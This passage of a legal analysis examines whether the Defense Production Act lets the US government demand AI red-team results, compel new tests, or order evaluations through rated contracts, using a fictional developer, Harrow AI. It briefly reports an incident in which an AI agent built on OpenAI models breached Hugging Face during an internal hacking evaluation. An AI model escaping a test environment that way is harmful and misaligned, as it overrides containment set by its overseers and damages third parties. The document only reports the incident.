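Opponents of the 2023 demand argued that President Biden was regulating AI and calling it an industry study. The questionnaire alone isn't enough to tell whether they were right, because a regulator and an analyst of defense supply could send the same questions for different purposes. The government's power to demand answers under Section 705 depends on its purpose.

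### Who objected, and in what words

Trade groups complained first. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, dismissed the order as a wish list of red tape. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed parts of it but warned that short deadlines would produce badly informed rules. Most of the legal objections to using the DPA came from state officials, think tanks and Republicans in Congress.

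In February 2024, twenty Republican attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to Fox News, they called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing AI models, supervising the work and shaping the models to the administration's liking. They also feared that officials would censor AI systems in the name of fighting disinformation. In a statement on the letter, the Utah Attorney General argued that the Act lets the President order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a technology.

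A House subcommittee took up the argument at a March 21 hearing, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called the use of the DPA "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head." Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute objected that Biden had acted while Congress was still debating what to do. Mace also doubted that Commerce could protect developers' secrets, since hackers had broken into Raimondo's own email the year before. That was a fair concern about the wisdom of the demand, but it has little bearing on whether the Act allowed it.

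Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the most developed legal argument at the hearing. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) conceded that Section 705 was the most relevant part of the Act but denied that it could support the demand. The National Taxpayers Union went further, calling the order a "backdoor licensing regime." Mehra, who was more careful, accepted that Biden had "plausibly derived" the disclosure requirements from Section 705 but thought the information would mostly help the government write future regulations.

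These critics tended to conflate three claims: that there was no emergency, that the Act exists to raise production, and that the government wanted the information to regulate safety. They are best considered separately because the statute treats them very differently.

### The claim that there was no emergency

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation wrote in a January 2024 press release that AI "is a reality, not an emergency." Chilson argued that AI had developed over decades, and that Google researchers had released the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. He added that Biden had imposed "ongoing" duties without saying what emergency they addressed or when it would end. Mace similarly argued that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had no natural end.

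All of this could be true without affecting Section 705. Congress let the President obtain information while the Act is in force, and it did not require a war, a declared emergency or a shortage. It could have added such a condition, as it did in Title III, which lets the President waive certain limits during a declared national emergency. Mehra herself quotes a passage in which Congress wanted critical supplies to be available "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency." Commerce did not have to claim an emergency to study parachutes in 2003.

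The objection that there is no emergency fails as a reading of Section 705. The lack of an emergency might still make a judge wonder whether Congress meant to grant so large a role in AI, but that question falls under the major questions doctrine.

### The claim that the Act exists to raise production

At the hearing, Representative Tim Burchett asked which goods Biden's order directed companies to produce. Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information." Burchett then asked whether anyone had used the Act to extract information rather than encourage production. Thierer knew of no case, and Chilson knew of none before Biden's order.

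They were wrong about the history. BIS had been sending industrial base surveys for decades, and Chilson himself acknowledged in his written testimony that the government commonly used Section 705 for such assessments.

His written argument was better than his answer to Burchett. He explained that the assessments help officials decide where to spend Title III money on new capacity. He argued that Biden's demand did not expand capacity and might reduce it, since a developer could keep its models small enough to avoid reporting. He also saw no shortage to fix, since the order described AI as advancing at "rapid speed."

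No survey raises production by itself, however, and a study can find that supply is ample. If the government could ask about a shortage only when one existed, officials would have to know about the shortage before sending the survey that could reveal it. Congress required only that a study assess the industrial base's ability to support the national defense.

Because of that requirement, Chilson's argument still has some force against particular questions, though it does not invalidate the whole survey. Red-team results, for example, are less obviously related to supply than the number of developers is.

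### The claim that the government wanted to police safety

Mace asked the witnesses whether a President could use the same justification to demand sensitive plans from companies in any new field of technology. Chilson replied that the order offered "no limiting principle." But Section 705 does limit such demands by the purpose of the inquiry. If the government's actual purpose was to control which models reached the public, its demand for the results fell outside that limit.

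There is good evidence that safety was a purpose. When Biden signed the order, the White House described its measures as an official would describe a safety rule, saying they would "ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public."

Still, the phrase "licensing regime" overstates what the order did. A licensing authority can refuse permission, but Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to block a release, set a passing score or order changes to a model. A developer could have reported alarming results and released the model the same day. Under the timetable BIS proposed in 2024, officials might not have seen the results until weeks after release, too late for a licensing decision. Huddleston also exaggerated when she told the subcommittee that developers had to submit to "government-run red teaming," since the order required them to report the results of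 their own tests.

Thierer's worry about "jawboning," or informal pressure from officials, is harder to dismiss. A government that holds a company's worst test results has some leverage over it, even without formal power to punish it. But the fact that officials could abuse the information does not show that they sought it for that purpose.

The attorneys general offered less support for their fear of censorship. Section 4.2 did not require developers to report how their models handled disinformation. Its closest language was a vague reference to the hazard of using software "to influence real or virtual events," and BIS later proposed an open-ended question about other safety information. An official could have misused either one, which is a reason to word them more precisely, but neither is much evidence of a hidden political plan.

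Mehra's version of the objection seems the most persuasive of the three. She thought the requirements looked "more oriented toward informing future regulatory frameworks" than toward protecting defense supplies. But information from a genuine study may later help someone write a rule. BIS, which writes export controls, routinely asks about them in its surveys. The objection succeeds only if the study was not genuine, or if some of the questions had no use in it.

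### The reply that a military buyer needs to know

At the hearing, the order's defenders mostly blamed Congress. Representative Gerald Connolly complained that it had passed only 31 laws that term, half of them naming post offices, and said its failure to act had created a vacuum for the President to fill. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said Biden had invoked the DPA "in absence of congressional action."

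This was a poor legal defense, and it may have helped the other side. If Biden used the DPA because Congress had not passed an AI safety law, then he was using it as a substitute for one. A government lawyer would not want to repeat the remarks, though a court would probably give them little weight because neither speaker worked for the administration.

BIS made a much better case in its September 2024 Federal Register notice by connecting the demand to defense supply. It warned that a model inside a military product might behave unpredictably where the margin for error is small, which could injure or kill someone. It also warned that an enemy might disable or manipulate the model. A buyer would want to know about both dangers before relying on a model.

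The notice gave four reasons for the demand, and they do not all support the same questions.

| BIS's reason | Information it would justify | How well it fits an industry study |
|---|---|---|
| Defense manufacturers will need advanced models | How many companies are developing them, or have the computing hardware to do so | Very well; it resembles asking how many firms can make a part |
| Unreliable models could cause accidents | How developers train models to handle different inputs, and their tests of safety and reliability | Well, if defense products are likely to use the models |
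| Enemies could disable or manipulate a model | Cybersecurity measures, resources and practices | Well, on the same condition |
| Adversaries or terrorists could use a model to build weapons | Red-team results on biological weapons, hacking and other hazards | Least well; the results describe a threat, and supply matters only when the government considers paying for countermeasures |

An opponent could answer that the Pentagon can refuse to sign a contract until the developer shows it the test results, but that works only when the Pentagon deals with the developer directly. A contractor that builds a commercial model into a radar system may never have seen the developer's files. The government may also want to compare several developers before it chooses one.

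In 2024, BIS's examples were less convincing than its reasoning. They were uses of AI in general, such as software that had piloted a jet-powered drone. BIS argued only that the much larger models covered by its rule "could" make such products better. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 made that claim easier to argue.

The buyer's argument is therefore sound within limits. It is strongest for red-team results on reliability and security, and weakest for the results that most worried Biden's advisers.

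### When the stated reason is not the real one

Lawyers call a false reason for an official act a pretext. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious," and a decision can fail that test if the agency hides its real reason. The DPA exempts its regulations from the APA's usual rulemaking procedures, but not from the APA's provisions on judicial review. The Supreme Court has held that the APA does not cover the President's own acts, so a developer would bring a pretext claim against BIS's survey or rule, not Biden's order.

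The leading case also involved the Commerce Department and a questionnaire. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But documents from the lawsuits showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office in 2017, and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. They tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office. Ross himself eventually approached the Attorney General, and the Justice Department sent its request in December 2017.

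In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this explanation was contrived and sent the decision back to Commerce. Chief Justice John Roberts still left agencies wide discretion. An official may start with a policy in mind, seek other agencies' support for it, and have unstated reasons alongside the stated one. Courts normally look only at the agency's own record, unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. Ross lost because the only reason he gave did not explain his decision.

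An AI developer would have trouble showing that kind of pretext, because Biden's officials were open about their interest in safety. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its proposed rule, it wrote that the information would be vital for ensuring that models met "stringent standards for safety and reliability," and in the same release it described the work as part of its defense industrial base surveys. If a court found both purposes genuine, it would have no basis for finding that one was a pretext for the other.

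In another way, though, the government's position is weaker than Ross's was. The Court held that Congress had given Ross the power to ask about citizenship, so in principle he could have tried again with an honest reason, although the administration ran short of time and dropped the question. Section 705 grants the power to collect information only for certain purposes. If BIS admitted that it wanted red-team results only to police consumer products, it would have no authority to demand them.

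A developer might therefore do better to skip the accusation of dishonesty and argue that the openly stated safety purpose falls outside the Act. For this Mehra relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed President Bill Clinton's order barring large federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Clinton had issued the order under a law on government purchasing. Mehra reads the decision as requiring a clear "nexus," or connection, between a President's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. The court struck the order down because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case is weaker authority for a nexus test than she suggests. But the judges first had to decide whether Clinton was buying goods or regulating employers, and they concluded from the order's effect on thousands of companies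 that he was regulating. An AI developer would want a court to judge an industry survey by its effect too.

The government would respond by citing *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's limits on entry from several countries. The Court accepted his national security reason despite his earlier statements about Muslims. Mehra, a critic of Biden's order, thinks courts might defer in the same way if Trump, to guard against foreign adversaries, ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities. This means she objects more to Biden's justification than to the kind of information he wanted. The comparison with *Trump v. Hawaii* may be too generous to the government, because presidents have unusual freedom in deciding which foreigners may enter the country and less in demanding records from American companies.

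### What the record offers each side

A challenger would first cite the White House's promise of safety before release and Ben Buchanan's similar remark in January 2024. It would add that BIS traced its proposed rule to Biden's order and did not identify a request from the Pentagon, although BIS surveys usually begin with a request from another agency.

The timing might help a challenger too. BIS sent its pilot survey in January 2024 but didn't publish its full defense rationale until September, after the attorneys general and the House subcommittee had attacked the demand. Courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it had at the time. The September notice would have supported a final rule, but BIS could not simply use it to justify the January survey. The most important document for that survey would be the statement of scope and purpose that BIS's regulation required before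 it sent the questions.

The government could reply that Biden's order referred to national defense from the start, that he told Commerce to consult the Secretary of Defense on which models to cover, and that BIS asked about the number of developers as well as the dangers of their products. It could also stress that Commerce had no power to stop a release. On this evidence, a pretext claim against the proposed rule would probably have failed. The January survey would have been more vulnerable to such a claim, depending on what BIS wrote down beforehand.

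The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sought such documents two weeks after Biden signed the order, filing Freedom of Information Act requests with Commerce and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024). After nearly two months without a response, it sued both agencies in federal court in Washington (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2024). The suit can decide only whether the public gets to see the records, not whether the government's demand for red-team results was lawful. But internal emails could matter a great deal in a later case. The government's account would look much stronger if they showed that BIS staff had been planning a study of the AI industry before the White House got involved. If they showed that White House lawyers had first settled on safety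 reporting and then searched for a statute to authorize it, the case would begin to resemble Ross's.

That matters for anyone drafting a new demand who asks the Pentagon for a letter of support. A letter in which officials choosing between AI models explain which test results they need would be valuable evidence, but one that Commerce wrote for the Pentagon to sign could do more harm than no letter.

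## Judging whether a demand asks for a report or for a new test

Even when the government is genuinely studying defense supply, its demands can exceed what Section 705 allows. Some facts about an AI model can be learned only by running an experiment, and it is doubtful that a power to obtain information lets the government make a developer run one.

### A demand letter with six requests

Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes to a fictional developer, Harrow AI, about its newest model, Harrow-3. BIS wants to know whether commercial models are secure and capable enough to help defend military supply networks, and it has completed the steps required before a survey. The letter contains six requests, each more demanding than the last.

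| Request | Words in Section 705 that best support it | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hand over the existing results of red-team tests | "obtain such information" | Very strong |
| 2. List every red-team test the company has run on the model | "require such reports" | Strong |
| 3. Hand over the raw transcripts of the cyberattack tests | inspection of "books, records, and other writings" | Strong, if the study needs that much detail |
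| 4. Calculate new success rates from those transcripts | "require such reports" | Fairly strong |
| 5. Run a new test, in which the model attacks a simulated supply network, and report the score | "obtain such information," read broadly | Weak |
| 6. Let officials test the model at the company's offices | inspection of "premises or property" | Uncertain; it depends on what the officials do there |

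### Handing over results, lists and transcripts

Harrow has little ground for withholding results it already has. Officials can describe them precisely, and the company only has to send them.

The list of tests may take more work, because Harrow may never have written one. But Congress let the President require reports as well as inspect records, and the power to require reports would add very little if companies only had to produce documents they already had. A company therefore can't refuse to write an answer just because the answer isn't already in its files.

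Deciding what counts as a test is harder. In Biden's order, the White House defined red-teaming as a "structured" effort. By that definition, an employee who spends an afternoon trying to trick the model probably hasn't run a test, but a program that sends the same 500 prompts to every new version each night probably has. A list of every run could have thousands of nearly identical lines, so BIS would do better to let Harrow group repeated tests and mark any it stopped early.

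The list should also cover accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." A request for test results could cover the incidents the bill excludes, provided the drafter asks about harm done during the tests as well as the scores.

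The statute's wording again covers the transcripts, because a log of prompts and replies is a record and probably a "writing" too. Section 705(b), as set out in the U.S. Code, lets a company like Harrow keep its original records where they are if it supplies a certified copy or agrees with the government on a statement of the information they contain. The second option suits a transcript with working attack code, because BIS could accept an agreed account of what the model achieved without storing the code.

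Harrow's best objection to this request is that BIS may not need thousands of pages of dialogue. They seem excessive if BIS only wants to compare success rates across the industry, but it has to read at least some of them to learn whether the model succeeded through skill or because of a mistake in the test.

### Calculating new figures from old data

For its own report, Harrow gave the model 40 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each. The model solved 18, each in four of its ten attempts, and never solved the other 22. Harrow therefore recorded a score of 45 percent. But a defender under attack may have time for only one attempt, so BIS asks how the model would have scored with one attempt and with three.

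Harrow can work this out without running the model again. The model succeeded in 72 of 400 attempts (18 × 4), or 18 percent. For three attempts, take one of the tasks it solved, where six of the ten attempts failed. The chance that three attempts picked at random from those ten all failed is:

6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 1/6

At least one of the three therefore succeeds 5/6 of the time, and the score across all 40 tasks is 45 percent × 5/6, or 37.5 percent. The same transcripts thus give three quite different impressions of the model:

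- 45 percent with ten attempts;
- 37.5 percent with three;
- 18 percent with one.

Harrow already had all the data behind the last two figures, though none of its documents contained them. BIS surveys have long required companies to produce figures they don't already have on file. The surveys usually include a request for a one-year forecast, which doesn't exist until someone at the company makes it. A manufacturer that reports how much of its capacity it uses may likewise have to divide what it made by what it could have made.

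A subpoena for documents ordinarily covers only existing documents, so Harrow could answer one by sending the transcripts and letting the government do the arithmetic. A survey question fits the power to "require such reports" much better than a subpoena does.

Some requests are harder to classify. BIS might ask Harrow to have security experts reread the old transcripts and grade how useful each failed attack would have been to a human hacker. That takes skilled labor and produces new judgments, but about old data. The government could defend it as a demanding report, but Harrow could reasonably argue that the expense goes beyond what answering a survey normally requires.

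A demand more clearly asks for a new test when the existing data cannot answer it. If Harrow tested the model only with its safeguards on, the score with them off cannot be calculated from those results, and someone would have to run the model again.

### The case against ordering a new test

The powers listed in Section 705 are most naturally read as covering what a company has, knows or can write down, but an order to build a simulated network and attack it would require the company to run a test it has not run.

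Congress used the same words in a separate law on the defense industrial base, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Data collection authority of President*. A heading can't override the text beneath it, but "data collection" describes gathering facts more naturally than ordering experiments.

The enforcement provision in Section 705(a) also suggests that Congress had documents and witnesses in mind. If someone refuses a subpoena, it lets a court order that person to testify, produce documents or both, but not to run a test. The government could instead rely on Section 706, which lets courts enforce compliance with any provision of the Act, but that would work only if Section 705 imposed a duty to test.

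The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones offer a partial comparison. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their own proceedings. A magistrate judge in New York refused, writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer." Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thinks the government would have a stronger footing under the DPA because the Act expressly allows some compulsion. But he was discussing Title I. Section 705 contains no comparable power to make a company perform work, so if the government demanded a new test under that section, it would be closer to the FBI's position than his comparison suggests.

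Ball and Frazier (2026) reach a similar conclusion about government vetting of AI models in *Kicking the Tires*. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help officials administer the Act, and they doubt that any of the Act's titles clearly authorizes compelled vetting. They object partly because they see little connection between most models and a specific defense effort. That objection would be weaker against BIS's letter to Harrow, which names such an effort, but their point about the modest role of the information power would still apply.

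### How Congress orders testing elsewhere

When Congress wants companies to run tests, it usually says so in the statute. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, covers testing and reporting in separate sections. Under Section 4, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can require companies to test a chemical if existing information is insufficient and testing is necessary to fill the gap. It must generally also find that the chemical may pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies make it in large amounts and many people come into contact with it. Under Section 8, EPA can require companies to report what they know or can reasonably find out, and to supply lists and copies of their health and safety studies.

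BIS's requests for Harrow's results and list of tests closely resemble Section 8. The agency's request for a new cyber test resembles Section 4, which has no equivalent in the DPA.

Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets EPA require the operator of a pollution source to keep records, make reports, install monitoring equipment and sample its emissions, and it lists each of these separately. If an order to "make such reports" already included an order to collect the measurements, Congress would have had little reason to mention sampling. A 1974 energy law also mentions sampling explicitly, letting officials inspect business premises and "inventory and sample any stock of fuels."

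The drug laws separate reports from tests even more carefully. Since 2007 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a company to study a drug already on the market for signs of serious risk. It must first find that the company's routine reports and the agency's own monitoring will not be enough. It can require a clinical trial only if it finds that a less demanding study will not be enough.

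In these laws, Congress treated testing as a larger imposition than reporting and set conditions on testing. Section 705 has conditions about purpose and duplicate data, but none about how dangerous a product must appear before the government can order a test, who chooses the method, or who pays. The lack of a payment rule stands out more because the section does cover witnesses' fees and mileage, which cost much less than an experiment.

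The wording of these laws is only indirect evidence of what Congress meant in 1950, because different Congresses wrote them for different problems, and most came decades after the DPA. It is better evidence of what Congress meant in 2003, when the environmental laws were decades old and Congress still let the President "obtain information" for industry studies without mentioning tests.

### The case for ordering one

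The government's best argument is that Congress did not limit "information" to existing information, although it did so for the offsets report.

The word "obtain" does not settle the question either, because it can cover information that does not exist yet. A homeowner who obtains an estimate from a builder expects the builder to measure the house first. If BIS asks a manufacturer for the weight of a part that nobody has weighed, the company would look unreasonable if it refused to weigh it. Weighing a part is a very small test, so reporting a fact cannot be perfectly separated from finding it out.

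Some AI tests are almost as easy. A developer may have an automated set of hacking tasks that it runs on every new model, and could run the same tasks on an older one within hours. If BIS wanted that score to complete an industry comparison, its request would impose less work than many ordinary surveys. Red-teaming a model for a new hazard can require hiring specialists, building a realistic environment and keeping the model inside it. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows that this containment can fail.

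The government could also argue that it needs a common test to study the industry properly, since developers test in different ways. The statute lets the President obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate," and comparable scores might be both.

If this argument were right, the government could demand any fact that an experiment would reveal. BIS could tell a carmaker to crash-test a hundred trucks because the Army might buy some, or tell a drug company to run a clinical trial. Congress probably did not give the President such a power without naming it. A court might accept an inexpensive test with tools the company already uses as part of preparing a report. It would be much less likely to accept the test in BIS's letter, which would require Harrow to build a new simulated network to the government's design.

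A drafter who needs that test could ask Harrow to run it voluntarily, or consider buying it through a government order.

### Letting officials test the model

The government has a stronger textual argument if officials run the test themselves, because Section 705 allows inspection of "premises or property." The best reason to think that inspecting a model means running it is that someone who just opens a trained model's file sees only billions of numbers.

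The ordinary use of the word "inspect" gives this argument some support. A vehicle inspection can include running the engine and testing the brakes, and an official who inspects a pump would probably expect to see it switched on.

However, legal drafters have often treated inspection and testing as separate acts. In 1950, when Congress wrote the DPA, the federal court rule on exchanging evidence let one side inspect, measure, survey or photograph the other's property. The rule-makers added testing and sampling in 1970, which suggests that a right to inspect property did not clearly include a right to test it when the DPA was written. The energy law on fuel stocks, which names both, also supports this reading.

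Much depends on what BIS's officials would do at Harrow's offices:

- **Watching a demonstration.** Officials see the model perform tasks that Harrow has chosen. This is close to an ordinary factory visit and has fairly good support in the text.
- **Using the model as a customer would.** Officials type their own prompts into a working version. This is an experiment, but it requires little from the company. If Harrow has already released the model, officials can simply buy access and need no special power.
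- **Testing a version without safeguards.** Harrow's engineers have to prepare the version, connect it to tools and supply the computing power. The company is now working on the government's test, which brings back most of the objections to ordering one.

Even where the statute permits an inspection, the Fourth Amendment limits how officials may carry it out. Ball and Frazier also doubt that the DPA supports "compelled disclosure of a model to the federal government." BIS can reduce but not remove that concern by leaving the weights on Harrow's machines and taking only a record of the test.

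The administration and members of Congress have recently approached access to models in other ways. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause in Trump's June 2026 order that says the section on voluntary reviews does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The clause does not amend the DPA, and a single inspection is not a license. But if BIS told Harrow to delay its release until officials had finished testing, the demand would look much like the preclearance that the section does not authorize.

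A bill introduced on November 10, 2026, would provide the missing authority. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model. The bill is weak evidence about what Section 705 allows, because its sponsors also wanted power over deployment, which Section 705 plainly doesn't give.

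BIS's safest course is to request the new cyber test and the on-site testing in a separate letter that makes compliance voluntary. Otherwise Harrow could use these two requests, the weakest in the demand, to challenge the whole demand and delay handing over results that the government is entitled to see.

### What the 2023 order required

People often describe Biden's order as a testing mandate. Ball and Frazier write that he used the DPA "to require AI model testing," and Mehra, in a brief for the Mercatus Center, refers to "testing and reporting requirements." Rozenshtein more accurately describes only a duty to report.

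The order's interim demand was clearly for "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted." "Has conducted" refers to tests already run, and "any" allows for the possibility that there were none.

The permanent wording, which would apply once the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued its guidance, is more ambiguous. It covered a model's performance "in relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST," without the words "has conducted." An official could argue that this change was deliberate, and that every company with a covered model would have to test it as NIST advised and report the results. The order's statement of principles slightly supports that argument, since it called for "standardized evaluations" of AI systems before use.

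Other parts of the order favor the narrower reading. Biden told NIST to write guidelines "to enable" developers to conduct red-team tests, which is an odd way to describe a duty. He also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of overseeing models that might help someone build biological or other unconventional weapons, "including requirements for safety evaluations." He would have had less reason to ask for these recommendations if Section 4.2 already required companies to test for those hazards.

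The broader reading probably never mattered in practice. NIST published draft guidance in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025, but it had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the order. The sentence about tests a company "has conducted" therefore seems to have applied the whole time the order was in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security also left NIST's guidance out of its proposed rule, which made it even harder to infer a duty to test.

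The order thus required companies to report results but, on its most natural reading, not to run tests. It offers no precedent for BIS's request that Harrow attack a simulated network.

### When a company has tested nothing

A duty to report only existing results can put developers that test their models at a disadvantage. Suppose Harrow runs 30 careful tests, four of which reveal serious problems, and a rival runs none. Harrow has to send the government those four findings, which could leak or hurt its chances of winning a contract, while the rival has nothing to report. An official who looked only at reported problems might conclude that the rival's model was safer.

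The duty could therefore discourage the testing that the government wants to learn from. A developer could keep testing but look less for the worst hazards, end a test at the first bad sign, or have an outside firm describe its findings by telephone and write nothing down.

Large developers have other reasons to test. They need to know whether their products work, customers ask about security, and a lab that skipped testing would get terrible publicity after an attack. Ball and Frazier argue that fear of such publicity could persuade labs to accept a voluntary government testing period. A major developer is therefore unlikely to do no testing. It would more plausibly leave one awkward subject untested or run superficial tests.

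The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, commented on the 2024 proposal in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024). It recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expand the quarterly reports beyond what the rule required, to give "a more valid representation of red-teaming results and safety practices." BIS already had part of a solution in its plan to make companies confirm when they had nothing to report. It could require the same confirmation for each hazard, so that leaving one out would not count as an answer.

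In Harrow's letter, it might ask:

1. For each hazard on the attached list, has the company, or anyone acting for it, tested this model? Give the dates and the version tested.
2. How many attempts did the testers make, which tools did the model have, and were its safeguards on?
3. Did anyone stop a test before its planned end? Explain why.
4. If nobody has tested for a hazard, write "not tested" and give the reason.
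5. Has an outside group run tests whose results the company has not received in writing? Name the group.

All five questions fit the power to require reports. Harrow already knows or can easily find out whether a test took place, and it can answer "not tested" without running anything. The official who certifies the survey would also have to vouch for that answer, which makes hiding a test riskier than leaving it out of a voluntary summary. BIS can use the answer to the last question to decide where to send its next letter.

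Some developers would object, with some justification, that having to answer "not tested" pressures them to test, since few companies would want to tell the government that they had never checked whether their model could help make a biological weapon. But they could still choose not to test, and that answer might be reasonable. A company whose model only translates speech, for example, could explain that it had no reason to test for self-replication. If BIS treated "not tested" as a violation, it would weaken its position by enforcing a duty that Section 705 probably doesn't create.

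The questions also can't produce results for tests that were never run. If every developer answered "not tested" for a serious hazard, the government would know about the gap but not how dangerous the models were. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts the DPA among the more promising existing powers over AI but concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need a new law. A general duty to test would probably need one too.

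## Ordering a test through a Title I contract

If Section 705 does not let the government make a developer run a new test, the government might try to buy one under Title I. A compulsory Title I order is still a paid purchase, and it could in principle be for an evaluation of an AI model.

### How a compulsory order works

Section 101(a), found in the U.S. Code under *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the President two powers. He can put contracts that promote the national defense ahead of all others and require "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" to accept them. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. The priority power does not cover contracts of employment, so officials could order an evaluation from a company but could not compel its individual testers to work.

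The Commerce Department handles most industrial goods and services under 15 CFR Part 700, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. It calls a compulsory order a "rated order" because each one has a priority rating. Under the May 2025 text of the rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a rated order needs:

- a rating, either DO or the higher DX, and a symbol for the defense program it supports;
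- a delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count);
- the signature of someone authorized to place such orders;
- a statement that the order is for national defense and that the recipient must follow the rules.

The recipient has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. In emergency preparedness cases, the deadline can be as short as 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or six hours if it has already occurred.

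The program symbol ties the order to an "approved program," the term in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* for a program with the written defense finding that Title I requires. A test of a model for a military logistics program could qualify, but a test of whether the same model endangers the public would need a different approved program. The rules also forbid ordering more than a program needs, so a program that uses one model can't justify testing every model on the market.

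### When a company may refuse

A company has to accept every rated order unless the rules provide otherwise, and it can't charge the government more than it charges for comparable work. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must reject the order but offer the earliest date it can manage. It may also refuse in five cases:

1. The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
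2. The order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed."
3. The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.
4. The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.
5. Filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the DPA or related laws.

These grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce," so Commerce can override any of them. The eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* shows a July 2026 change somewhere in Part 700, so a company should check the current wording before relying on any of these grounds.

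### An order for "testing services"

Suppose the Pentagon sends Harrow AI, the fictional developer from BIS's demand letter, a DO-rated order to test Harrow-3 against a simulated supply network. Harrow sells access to its models but has never sold tests.

Harrow would reply that testing is a "service not performed." The Pentagon could answer that Harrow regularly red-teams its own models, and that the rule refers to services a company does not perform rather than services it does not sell. Harrow would then do better to rely on the own-use ground, because it tests only for itself.

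A company has less room to refuse on that ground once it has sold any of what the government wants. If Harrow ran 30 evaluations in the past two years and sold three of them to banks, it would have to accept rated orders for three evaluations or for a tenth of its output, whichever was greater. An AI company that sells testing as a sideline is therefore easier to compel than one that tests only for its own use.

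But the Pentagon wants a test that Harrow has never run for anyone, in an environment Harrow would have to build. Under the ordinary reading of the rules, Harrow could refuse, and the Pentagon would have to ask Commerce to direct Harrow to accept. The statute determines whether Commerce can do that.

The government would emphasize the word "capable," since Congress did not limit the power to companies that already sell the product being ordered. According to Rozenshtein, James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has documented that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security take this view. Baker himself thinks that if Congress had meant to make companies accept orders for products they don't ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly.

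The 2020 order for General Motors ventilators is a weak precedent for the agencies' view, because General Motors had already begun working with an established ventilator maker before President Trump invoked the Act, and the company did not challenge the order in court.

Another phrase in Section 101(a) helps Harrow. The President may require a company to accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority," which suggests that the company already has similar orders and the government wants its own filled first. No other customers are waiting for Harrow's tests. The government could plausibly reply that the test would take engineers and chips away from Harrow's paying customers, so it still needs priority over their orders. But that reasoning would let the government order almost anything a company could do.

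It would be easier for the Pentagon to place the rated order with a firm that sells AI evaluations, because that firm would have no ground for claiming that it doesn't perform the service. A company filling a rated order must use rated orders to get what it needs from its suppliers, so the firm could move ahead of other customers for computing power and ordinary access to Harrow-3. But the firm could not easily get a version of the model that Harrow doesn't offer to anyone, because Harrow could reject that order on the same grounds as before.

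Rated orders can't be used to obtain items related to developing biological warfare capabilities unless the President or the Defense Secretary has authorized the development. This restriction probably doesn't cover a biological hazard test that measures a model's answers, but a test in which people follow the model's instructions in a laboratory might come closer to being covered.

### Controlling who gets a model

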